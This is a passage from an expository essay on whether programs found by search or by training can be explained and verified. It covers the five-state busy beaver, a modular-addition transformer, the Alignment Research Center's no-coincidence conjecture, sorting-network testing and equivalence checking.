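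The hypercube's dimension *d* can't be much larger than this. Its corners are different orders, so 2^*d* is at most *n*!, which is less than *n*ⁿ. Therefore *d* is less than *m* × 2^*m*, which is only twice what the construction achieves. The proof doesn't close this gap, and it covers only values of *n* that are powers of two.

Libedinsky (2026), in *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI*, adds that these evenly spread orders were already famous in another field, where people use them to choose well-spaced sample points for numerical estimates, including in finance. The researchers searched AlphaEvolve's logs for signs that it had borrowed the idea from that field and found none.

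The logs show that the search had earlier found programs that reverse binary digits, then dropped them. It dropped them because the score added up the results for every *n* from 10 to 50, and those programs did badly unless *n* was a power of two. The search later found the same simple rule inside a longer program that also worked for the other values of *n*.

### The five-state busy beaver

A busy beaver is the Turing machine that runs longest before stopping, among all those with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and do eventually stop. With two symbols and five states, the record is 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine by computer search in 1989, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no other five-state machine beats it. Its complete rules are:

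| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | write 1 and stop | write 0, go left, state A |

In 1993, Pascal Michel published an analysis that reduces the machine's run of forty-seven million steps to fifteen numbers. These are the values of *n* at the moments when the machine is in state A on a 0, with an unbroken row of *n* 1s to its right and nothing else on the tape.

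From there, the machine crosses the row and extends it to *n* + 4 ones. It turns round one place before the end and comes back, cycling through states A, C and E. A leaves the 1 it reads, while C and E replace theirs with 0, so each group of three 1s becomes one 1 and two 0s. The remainder when *n* is divided by 3 determines what happens at the left-hand end. If the remainder is 2, the machine arrives there in state E, reads a 0 and stops.

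Otherwise, it fills the gaps one at a time. Each time, it goes right to the next gap, fills it, returns and adds two 1s on the left. If *n* = 3*k*, there are *k* + 1 gaps, so the new row has 3*k* + 4 + 2(*k* + 1) = 5*k* + 6 ones. If *n* = 3*k* + 1, it adds an extra two 1s before it starts filling. So the whole run follows this rule:

- 3*k* becomes 5*k* + 6, after 5*k*² + 19*k* + 15 steps.
- 3*k* + 1 becomes 5*k* + 9, after 5*k*² + 25*k* + 27 steps.
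- 3*k* + 2 leads to a stop, after 6*k* + 12 steps.

A blank tape is a row of length 0, and from there the rule gives

0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366, 12,284.

The last number is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine stops. Adding up the steps for all fifteen numbers gives exactly 47,176,870.

The rule resembles the Collatz program, which also treats numbers differently according to a remainder. The rule explains what every part of the machine does. It also explains why the run takes so long, because the row grows by about two-thirds each time and filling it takes time proportional to the square of its length. It doesn't explain why a remainder of 2 first appears at the fifteenth number. If the remainders were random, a run would get through the first fourteen numbers without a remainder of 2 about once in 292 tries. Since there are nearly 17 trillion five-state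 machines, some were bound to run for a long time by chance, and the search for a record picks those out.

The six-state machine Antihydra has an equally short description, but nobody knows whether it stops. Its behaviour amounts to starting from 8 and repeatedly multiplying by 3/2, rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, …

Antihydra stops if, at any point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Equivalently, a balance starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one, and Antihydra stops if the balance reaches −1. After the ten numbers above, the balance is 11.

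Suppose odd and even numbers came up like fair coin flips. Let *r* be the chance that the balance ever falls below its current value. It falls on the next step with probability ½. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall three levels to get below where it started, so *r* = ½ + ½*r*³, which gives *r* ≈ 0.618. The probability of falling twelve levels, from 11 to −1, is therefore 0.618¹², about 1 in 322. Because the balance tends to rise, the chance of it ever reaching −1 keeps shrinking.

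Almost everyone who has looked at the problem expects Antihydra to run forever. But the numbers it generates aren't random, and nobody has proved that the odd and even terms stay anywhere near balanced. People understand the mechanism of both machines equally well, but the five-state machine stops soon enough for a computer to simulate its whole run.

### A network that adds on a circle

The last example is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It was trained by gradient descent, which did not score it for readability, and it learned to add whole numbers modulo 113. That means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Williamson says the network discovered the Fourier transform, a standard way to break patterns into waves.

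Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), about a year after other researchers had drawn attention to the odd way such networks learn. The network places the numbers around a circle, with *a* at an angle of 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, using the school formula

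cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and its partner for the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer, because 113 is prime.

One circle isn't enough in practice, because with *k* = 1 the neighbouring wrong answers score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. Adding the scores for *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1.85 for any other, since a number that is close to the answer on one circle is usually further away on the other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used five values of *k*. They tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's calculation, and found that it failed without those five values but still worked when they removed the others.

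The formula describes an ideal version of the network. The actual network's neurons can only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with 0, so many of them work together to approximate the products of sines and cosines. The formula doesn't show how accurate that approximation is.

It also doesn't apply to every network that learns the task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that some similar networks take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding the angles. For angles *x* and *y*, the midpoint lies in the direction (*x* + *y*)/2 or directly opposite, so doubling its direction gives *x* + *y*. Its distance from the centre is |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)|, so if the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre and gives little information about the answer. The network then has to rely on its other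 circles.

### What the explained cases share

Symmetry helped people explain several of these programs. Strassen's method comes from a triangle, the addition network from a circle, and the hypercube from independent choices between two mirror-image arrangements. AlphaDev's routines and the busy beaver have much less symmetry, but they are repetitive, so understanding one repetition is enough to understand most of the program. Most of the sorting routine consists of standard comparators, and the busy beaver goes through the same cycle fourteen times before it stops.

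Small size makes a program easier to explain, as it did for AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Turing machine 600720 has just three states and remains unexplained for most inputs. AlphaEvolve's program was long, but people explained it within days because only a small part of it had any effect.

All of these programs also had exact mathematical goals, so people knew what an explanation had to prove and could use existing ideas such as the Fourier transform. A program that recognises faces has no comparable specification. Specialists spent days or years explaining the mathematical programs because they found the results interesting, and few programs found by search will ever get that much attention.

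Even with symmetry, an exact goal and expert attention, people can't always explain what a search finds. FunSearch found a record-breaking "cap set", a large set of points on an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three in a line. Jordan Ellenberg worked on both that project and the hypercubes. He and his colleagues still have no satisfying explanation of why the cap set is so large, and they acknowledge that there may not be one.

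Ellenberg and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve has matched or slightly improved the best known examples in dozens of problems, and that the slight improvements are typically hard to interpret. The hypercube program, by contrast, beat the earlier construction by a margin that grows with *n*. A program can gain a few percent on one fixed problem through a lucky arrangement, as the 60-comparator sorting network may do. Luck is much less likely to help for every *n* from 10 to 50, so scoring programs on many sizes favors those with a general rule, which people can look for. However, Ellenberg and colleagues note that scoring FunSearch's programs on many sizes at once has usually given weak results.

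## Whether a program that works must have a reason for working

FunSearch's record-breaking cap set may have no explanation, as its discoverers accept. Wolfram expects most trained systems to be like that. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), the Alignment Research Center, a research group that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, conjectures nearly the opposite for one class of circuits. If a circuit in this class has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random circuit, the conjecture holds that the property has a reason a computer can check quickly. Wolfram and the Center could both be right, because the conjecture doesn't require a reason that people can understand.

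### Systems that "happen to work"

In Wolfram's view, all that anyone can usually say about why a trained system succeeds is that an irreducible process "happens to work".

He thinks training succeeds on tasks where a great many programs do "more or less the right thing". But if a task requires one particular irreducible computation, as exact mathematics often does, he expects training usually to fail, because the system would have to get every step right.

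Wolfram also argues that anyone who wants to guarantee in advance what a system will do has to keep it reducible, and so gives up the full power of computation. He admits that useful tasks might not need that power, but as evidence that they do, he points out that his evolved rule arrays used apparently irreducible processes even for very simple tasks. This shows only that the search found such solutions, not that the tasks need them. The 50-step task, for instance, also has a tidy solution.

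Wolfram says every irreducible system also contains pockets of reducibility. The molecules of a gas move in very complicated ways, yet the gas as a whole follows simple laws. Large machine-learning systems have regularities too. For example, their errors fall along smooth curves during training. But Wolfram says it isn't clear that such regularities would reveal how a system processes information.

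### An exact law in a messy process

Israeli and Goldenfeld's method of grouping an automaton's cells into blocks is one way to find pockets of reducibility. They label each block of *N* cells 0 or 1 according to its contents, then apply a simpler rule to the labels for one step. They compare the result with the labels they get by running the original automaton for *N* steps and then labelling the blocks. If the two always agree, the simpler rule is an exact law of the original automaton, although it ignores the details inside the blocks.

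Reducing Rule 110 to Rule 0 revealed little, but Rule 146 is a better example. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour were 111, 100 or 001. Wolfram puts the rule in his class 3, whose members typically produce random-looking patterns. We can divide the row into blocks of three and label a block 1 only if all its cells are 1.

Suppose three cells in a row are 1 after a step. Neighbouring cells share two of the three old values that determine them. If the first cell came from 100, the second must have come from 001, and the third would have come from old values beginning with 01, which never produce a 1. If the first cell came from 001, the same problem would arise at the second cell. All three cells must therefore have come from 111, so there were five 1s in a row before the step.

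Going back two more steps gives seven 1s and then nine, so a block is solid after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were solid at the start. With solid blocks labelled 1, this is Rule 128.

The same reasoning shows that a solid run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step, whatever the surrounding cells are, so a run of 101 cells shrinks to three after 49 steps. Nobody needs to simulate the rest of the row to know this, and it would remain true even if someone proved Rule 146 irreducible.

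Suppose a search has to find a rule that leaves no three 1s in a row after 50 steps, starting from rows whose longest run of 1s is 101 cells. The law explains why Rule 146 succeeds. If the search instead needed one particular cell to be 1 after 50 steps, the law would usually not help. To explain why a program works, a pocket of reducibility must cover the property in the specification.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

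The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. Nobody has proved that 3 makes up 10% of the digits of π in the long run. If the share turned out to be 11%, Gowers would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

The Alignment Research Center turned this idea into an exact statement about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit maps different inputs to different outputs, so the circuit's input can always be recovered from its output. A circuit with 3*n* wires, each carrying a bit, has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

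The conjecture is that there is a verifier, a program whose running time is at most some power of its input's length, that takes a circuit and an "advice string" and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice string makes the verifier accept. The string's length is at most some power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

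Property P is very unlikely to arise by chance. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible inputs, each of these has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of giving an output that ends in *n* zeros. The probability that none does is about

(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*).

For *n* = 20, this is about 1 in 10^455,000. The Center suggests building random circuits from *n*² layers of *n* gates, with each gate acting on three wires. For *n* = 20, that gives 8,000 gates and fewer than 10^70,000 possible circuits, so we shouldn't expect even one to have property P by chance.

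Yet some circuits do have property P. A circuit that flips every bit has it because any input ending in zeros becomes an output ending in ones. That reason fits in one sentence, and according to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some reason of manageable length.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

The second condition allows the verifier to accept some circuits that lack property P. The Alignment Research Center shows why this is necessary with an example. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2*n*. Only 2^*n* different inputs to the scrambled part end in *n* zeros, so the chance that none of them gives an output ending in *n* zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept the circuits that have P by this kind of luck. But the only reason that can be given for their having P is that the first *n* bits don't change,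 which is equally true of the circuits that lack it, so the verifier has to accept those too.

Without this allowance, the conjecture would almost certainly be false. The existence of a verifier that rejected every circuit without property P would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. That equality would mean that every yes-or-no problem with short checkable proofs for its "yes" answers also has them for its "no" answers.

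The link comes from a simple construction. Given an ordinary circuit *C*, build a reversible one that takes *x*, *y* and *z*, leaves all three alone if *C*(*x*) is 1, and flips every bit of *z* if *C*(*x*) is 0. An input whose *z* is all zeros keeps its zeros only if *C*(*x*) is 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when *C* never outputs 1. (The Center's footnote has this the wrong way round, but the conclusion still holds.)

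The allowance lets the verifier accept any circuit whose apparent structure might produce the property. It only has to reject nearly all the circuits that look random.

### When does success need a reason?

In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader defends Wolfram's view by arguing that some mathematical facts are true for no reason beyond the calculation that confirms them. The reader's example is that some arbitrary automaton runs for 15,000 steps without stopping.

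Jacob Hilton, one of the Center's researchers, replies that such facts aren't surprising enough for the principle to cover them. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen, and none of those ten needs a reason. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to expect by chance, given the number of possibilities.

By this accounting, a search that tries thousands of rule arrays has a good chance of finding one that lasts exactly 50 steps, so its success needs no deeper reason. There is also no coincidence to explain in Turing machine 600720 computing its strange function, because nobody chose the function in advance.

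Massalin's sign program, by contrast, must have a reason for working, and people have found it. The program's four instructions occupy 64 bits, so there are at most 2^64 programs of that length, but it gives the right answer for all 4,294,967,296 inputs. Even if each answer were independently right with probability ½, the chance that any program of that length got them all right would be less than 1 in 2^4,000,000,000.

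The same test applies to trained systems. Suppose a search chooses among 2^1,000 programs and finds one that answers 900 yes-or-no questions correctly. If the programs' answers are like coin tosses, selection alone can account for that. If the program then answers a million new questions correctly, or even 90% of them, selection can't account for it. The reason may be dull, for instance that the answer is nearly always "yes". So the program's success on new questions needs an explanation, but that explanation may not be short.

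### The evidence for the conjecture

Evidence for the conjecture is thin. The Alignment Research Center formulated it in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for some time before publishing it. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the center's researchers report that small circuits with property P have obvious structure, but they don't know whether this holds for larger circuits.

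They also proved a similar statement about graphs. Suppose a graph has three groups of *n* points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√*n*. The graph will have about *n*^1.5 triangles. If it has substantially more than *n*^1.75, a verifier that doesn't have time to count them can detect this using a short advice string. The researchers thought the setting was too simple for them to learn much about circuits from the result.

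*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This gives critics more claims to try to refute, but doesn't make the conjecture more likely to be true. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center say that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The Center expects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

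Much of Wolfram's position could still hold if the conjecture were proved. The conjecture is that an advice string exists, not that anyone can find it. The Center also says that it wants explanations a computer can use, for example to estimate how often a network will fail, rather than explanations people can understand. There might therefore be a reason for everything a network does well, even if people had no explanation of the kind Wolfram has in mind.

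### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes how hard it is to find such explanations even for tiny networks. The networks in one family read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 | complete |
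| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The smallest network has two neurons. In an ideal version the Center built by hand, the neurons end up holding max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₀) and max(0, *x*₀ − *x*₁), where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the two numbers. Only one of these values can be positive, and it shows which number is larger.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. The Center divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. Within each region, the network multiplies each number by a fixed weight and compares the results. This always gives the right answer in four regions, but in the other two the weights differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network errs when the numbers are almost equal. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate.

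The Alignment Research Center uses "explanation" to mean an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its structure instead of measured on examples. It judges whether an explanation is complete by counting bits of surprise, much as in Hilton's reply. For this network, the signs and rough sizes of the parameters account for 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions for 4, and the nearly equal weights for 22. Training plausibly applied about as much selection as the total of 40 bits, so no surprise is left to explain.

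Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 432-parameter network, the Center looked for neurons with recognisable functions and found that five of the 16 roughly track maximums. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the maximum falls to the second-largest.

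The Alignment Research Center used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many more connections, and the Center couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. The Center says it would be a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computing.

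The handmade network has 22 neurons and therefore 726 parameters, so the readable design is larger here, as the first premise would suggest. But it is also more accurate, and nobody has shown that a readable network with 95.3% accuracy needs more than 432 parameters.

Other people have tried to explain the trained network. In the discussion *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader describes four neurons with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fits the neurons' behaviour well, but the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce it. Another reader found that the network became 100% accurate when every number except the two largest was set to zero. Neither account had led to a confirmed estimate of the network's accuracy. In August 2026, Hilton still presented such networks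 as uninterpreted in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

This result fits Wolfram's view, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Center is trying to account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. There may be a good reason why the network usually finds the second-largest number, but no comparable reason why it fails on 4.7% of lists instead of 3% or 6%.

### Do simpler explanations have to be wrong?

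Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, claims to prove limits on what any explanation can achieve. The central result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, treats a model as a function *f* and an explanation of it as a function *g*. If the Kolmogorov complexity of *g* is lower than that of *f* by more than a constant, then *g* and *f* differ on at least one input.

If *g* and *f* agreed on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for *g* would then also compute *f*, so *f* couldn't be more complex than *g*.

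The theorem is true, but "explanation" in it means a simpler substitute for the model. The account of merge sort, with its invariant, doesn't sort anything, so it isn't a substitute for merge sort and can't give a wrong output. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it.

The theorem compares an explanation with the complexity of *f*, which depends only on the function and not on the size of the model. If a network with a billion parameters always outputs 0, "it always outputs 0" describes its behaviour perfectly.

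Even where a simpler substitute has to differ from the model, the difference may not matter. The rule "give the position of the second-largest number" is presumably much simpler than an exact description of what the 432-parameter network does. The rule disagrees with the network on 4.7% of typical lists, and the network is wrong on every one of those lists. The differences may also fall only on inputs that have probability zero, in which case the simpler explanation has zero average error, contrary to Rao's claim that this error must be positive too.

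Rao makes a stronger claim, that almost every yes-or-no function of *n* bits is so irregular that an explanation even slightly shorter than its table of 2^*n* entries must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false for large *n*. An explanation can store the first 60% of the table and, for the rest, always give whichever answer is more common there. It will be wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, which is 20% of all inputs.

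The paper's method works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. But trained networks are very different from random functions. With only 100 yes-or-no inputs, the table would have about 10^30 entries, far more than any network has parameters.

### Readable rules and expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a stronger conclusion from the history of AI. In the 1980s, developers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules. Cheng's argument about large language models runs:

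1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. They then have a set of human-readable rules that describes what it does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the second step.

"Expert system" has two meanings in the argument. In the third step, it means any set of readable rules. In the fourth, the evidence is about the systems that people actually built, mostly from what specialists could tell them. The failure of those systems doesn't show that every readable set of rules would fail.

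In Michie's soybean example, the learned rules beat the plant pathologist's own and were readable enough for him to adopt, although they didn't come from interviews. They are far simpler than a language model, but they show that rules a specialist can read may be better than any the specialist could have dictated.

The argument also depends heavily on how many rules count as readable. A language model runs on simple instructions such as "multiply these numbers and add the results", and anyone can read each one. If a list of billions of such instructions counts as readable, the fourth step of the argument is false. If only short lists count, the argument requires that no short list could match a language model, and the history of expert systems doesn't establish that.

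Cheng also argues that rules are the wrong kind of description for skills in which many continuous quantities depend on one another. One example is a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the force he applies, the gap between the bones and much else. But the planets also pull on one another continuously, and Newton's law of gravity describes this in one line. And Wolfram found his rule arrays opaque even though they contain only 0s and 1s.

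Even if the argument worked, it would show only that readable rules can't describe some of what a language model does, not that this part contains everything valuable. A model could also have useless parts that nobody can explain, like the bloated code that genetic programming produces.

### The cost of finding the parts that matter

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often look for a small part that reproduces the whole network's behavior on some task. No fast method can always find the smallest such part unless P equals NP.

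To see why, suppose a circuit outputs 1 exactly when a smaller circuit *B* outputs 1 or a separate input *a* is 1. If *B* never outputs 1, the wire carrying *a* is enough on its own. Otherwise, some of *B* has to stay. A method that always found the smallest sufficient part would therefore reveal whether *B* ever outputs 1, which is the satisfiability problem. The same difficulty can arise in neural networks, because on inputs of 0 and 1, a neuron that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) acts as an AND gate and one that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) acts as a NOT gate.

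This worst-case result means that every fast method fails on some networks, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. It also concerns how hard it is to find an explanation, not whether a short one exists. If *B* never outputs 1, that fact is a short explanation of why *B* can be ignored, even if it takes a long time to discover.

People often solve particular cases of problems that are hard in general. A satisfiability solver found Wolfram's smallest rule arrays. It could establish that no smaller array would work, but it couldn't show why the ones it found did.

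## Checking a program that nobody can explain

People can be certain that Wolfram's smallest rule arrays compute the right function without knowing why they work, because verification only requires showing that a program meets its specification. Some methods run the program on well-chosen inputs, while others compare it with a simpler program or search only among programs that come with proofs. For trained networks, however, the practical checks have so far depended on knowing how the network works.

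### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on all such methods. No checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the function that the program computes has a given property, such as sorting every list. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

To see why, suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program sorts every list. For any program A and input *x*, we can build a program B that first runs A on *x*, ignores the result, and then sorts its own input by merge sort.

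If A eventually stops on *x*, B sorts every list. If A runs forever, B never reaches the second stage and sorts nothing. The checker's result for B would therefore show whether A stops on *x*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every A and *x*, so the checker can't exist.

The same construction works for other properties if we replace merge sort with any program that has the property. (If a program that never produces output also has it, we use the opposite property.)

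Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must give a correct verdict on every program. It doesn't apply to a checker that can answer "don't know", and all the verdicts such a checker does give can still be correct. This kind of checker suits program search, which can discard a candidate it can't verify and try another.

The proof also works only in a language where B can contain an arbitrary program A. Sorting networks, circuits and short sequences of instructions without jumps can't contain an arbitrary program. They always stop, so anyone with enough time can check them by running them on every input.

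### When testing amounts to proof

Passing a set of tests usually leaves some doubt about whether a program is correct. Running a million random tests would catch the single mistake in the faulty version of Massalin's sign program only about one time in 4,300.

A manageable set of tests can prove that a sorting network is correct. According to the *0-1 principle*, which is used to prove Batcher's design correct, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list.

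If a sorting network fails on some list, it also fails on a list of 0s and 1s. Suppose the network's output puts a number *a* ahead of a smaller number *b*. We can replace every number in the original list with 1 if it is at least *a* and with 0 otherwise. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator outputs the replacements of the numbers it output before, in the same positions. The new output therefore has a 1 where *a* was and a 0 where *b* was, which is the wrong order.

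A network with 16 inputs needs only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests, one for each list of 0s and 1s, although 16 different numbers can arrive in 20,922,789,888,000 orders. We can skip the 17 lists that are already in order, because no comparator changes them. Every other list is necessary, because for each one there is a network that sorts all the lists of 0s and 1s except that one.

A laptop can run these tests in well under a second. They prove that the 60-comparator network is correct, but they don't explain how its last 28 comparators work.

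The tests are conclusive only because people have explained a fact about all comparator networks. Passing the same tests would not prove that other kinds of programs sort correctly. For example, a program that counts the 0s in its input, outputs that many 0s, and fills the rest of the list with 1s would pass all 65,536 tests, but it would turn the list 5, 3 into two 1s.

### Comparing a program with a plain version

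Another method is equivalence checking, which compares the program a search found with a plain reference program for the same task. For programs without loops, the checker treats the inputs as unknowns and goes through each program one instruction at a time, writing every intermediate value as a formula. If the two final formulas simplify to the same expression, the programs agree on every input. Otherwise, the checker can use a solver to look for an input on which they differ. The solver either finds one or proves that there isn't one, unless it runs out of time.

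For example, here are two ways to average whole numbers from 0 to 255, rounding down:

```
plain:    (x + y) / 2
unusual:  (x AND y) + (x XOR y) / 2
```

AND keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and XOR keeps those that are 1 in just one of the numbers. Adding *x* and *y* counts each shared 1 twice and every other 1 once, so *x* + *y* = 2(*x* AND *y*) + (*x* XOR *y*). The two programs therefore agree in ordinary arithmetic.

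The two programs can give different results in 8-bit registers. If *x* is 200 and *y* is 100, the sum is 300, which doesn't fit, so the register keeps 300 − 256 = 44 and the plain program returns half of that, 22. The unusual program returns 64 + 86 = 150, the correct average. An equivalence checker would report this difference but wouldn't show which program was wrong. Someone still has to verify the reference program, which is easier when it is readable.

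*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) describes equivalence checks on 15 pairs of arithmetic routines, most of them for cryptography. The proofs total about 19,000 lines. One routine had been optimised in several stages. The researchers already had a proof that the original was correct, so they only had to prove each new version equivalent to the one before it.

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines random search with equivalence checking. It starts with code from Fiat Cryptography, a system that turns a mathematical description of arithmetic into code and proves the code correct. The search repeatedly reorders instructions or chooses a different instruction for some operation, times the result on a real processor, and keeps the change if the code is no slower. An equivalence checker in Fiat Cryptography then compares the finished code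 with the original. The checker has its own formal proof of correctness, and the whole approach depends on that proof, according to the survey *Formalization of security* (2026).

According to the project page, the code CryptOpt generates runs much faster on many processors than the code that the standard compilers GCC and Clang produce, and sometimes faster than code that experts optimised by hand. Kuepper and colleagues reported the fastest known arithmetic for two widely used cryptographic systems, including the one used for Bitcoin signatures, on Intel processors that were recent at the time.

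We can trust a program's answers without knowing why one order of instructions is faster than another. But CryptOpt's programs are easier to check because it rearranges a known calculation instead of inventing a new one. Programs with loops are harder to check because no fixed number of steps covers every input. A proof then usually needs an invariant, like the one for merge sort, and a useful invariant is already a large part of an explanation. An automatic tool may find an invariant, but the invariant could be too long for anyone to read.

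### Searching among programs that come with proofs

For some problems, it is enough to check each answer. For instance, we can check a claimed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors together, without knowing how anyone found them.

Levin search uses this idea to solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs all programs at once, giving a program of *l* bits about 2^(−*l*) of the computer's time, and stops when one produces a correct answer. If the right program is *l* bits long, the search takes up to about 2^*l* times as long as running that program alone. For a 100-bit program, that is a factor of about 10³⁰.

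Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed this huge factor and the need for easily checked answers. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) emphasises, Hutter's algorithm searches through proofs instead of programs. Given an exact specification and an input *x*, it does three jobs in parallel:

- With 10% of the computing time, it goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program *p* meets the specification and never takes longer than some time bound *t*(*x*).
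- With another 10%, it calculates these time bounds for the input *x*.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs whichever proven program currently has the lowest bound. It tries for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time, until a program finishes.

For any program *p* with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (the time needed to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*,

where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*.

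The factor of 5 comes from the third job. Once the algorithm has found *p* and its time bound, its final attempt may take up to 2*t*(*x*) steps, and the earlier attempts together take fewer than 2*t*(*x*). The total is at most 4*t*(*x*) steps, which take as long as 5*t*(*x*) steps at full speed because the job gets only 80% of the time.

If there is a much faster way to multiply matrices, and its correctness and speed can be proved, then Hutter's algorithm already takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered the method yet.

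The constants make this useless in practice, and Hutter calls his bounds on them "tremendous". The algorithm tries proofs in order of length, so *c* is roughly proportional to 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, *c* is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

The result still matters for the first premise, that efficiency removes readable structure. Hutter's algorithm fits on half a page, and its answers are right because it runs only programs it has proved correct. On large enough inputs, it is almost as fast as any program with a suitable proof. So a program can be close to the fastest in this sense and still have a short explanation, even if the program it finds and runs is baffling.

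### Proofs about trained networks

Practical work on neural networks gives more reason to think that verification can depend on explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to test every one. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of lists.

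The researchers worked out how the networks do this. A transformer reads a list by giving each item a share of its attention. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If a list contains 50 and 47, the network gives 50 about 41 times as much attention as 47. It then copies what it attends to into its answer, so the answer is usually the largest number. The hardest cases are lists such as 50, 49, 49, 49, where the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention.

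They used this account to write 102 kinds of proof, each giving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each proof has a calculation on the network's parameters and an argument that the calculation can never overestimate accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. If a proof doesn't use what a part of the network does, it has to assume the worst case for that part.

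| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound overlapping parts separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It uses the way attention averages its inputs to show that the network must get a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer to check.

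The last two rows differ because the worst cases of separate parts may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds *y* to a score and another subtracts *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A proof that considers each part alone has to allow for 0 from the first and −10 from the second, so it can only show that the total is at least −10. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same *y* can cancel the terms first and get the exact total.

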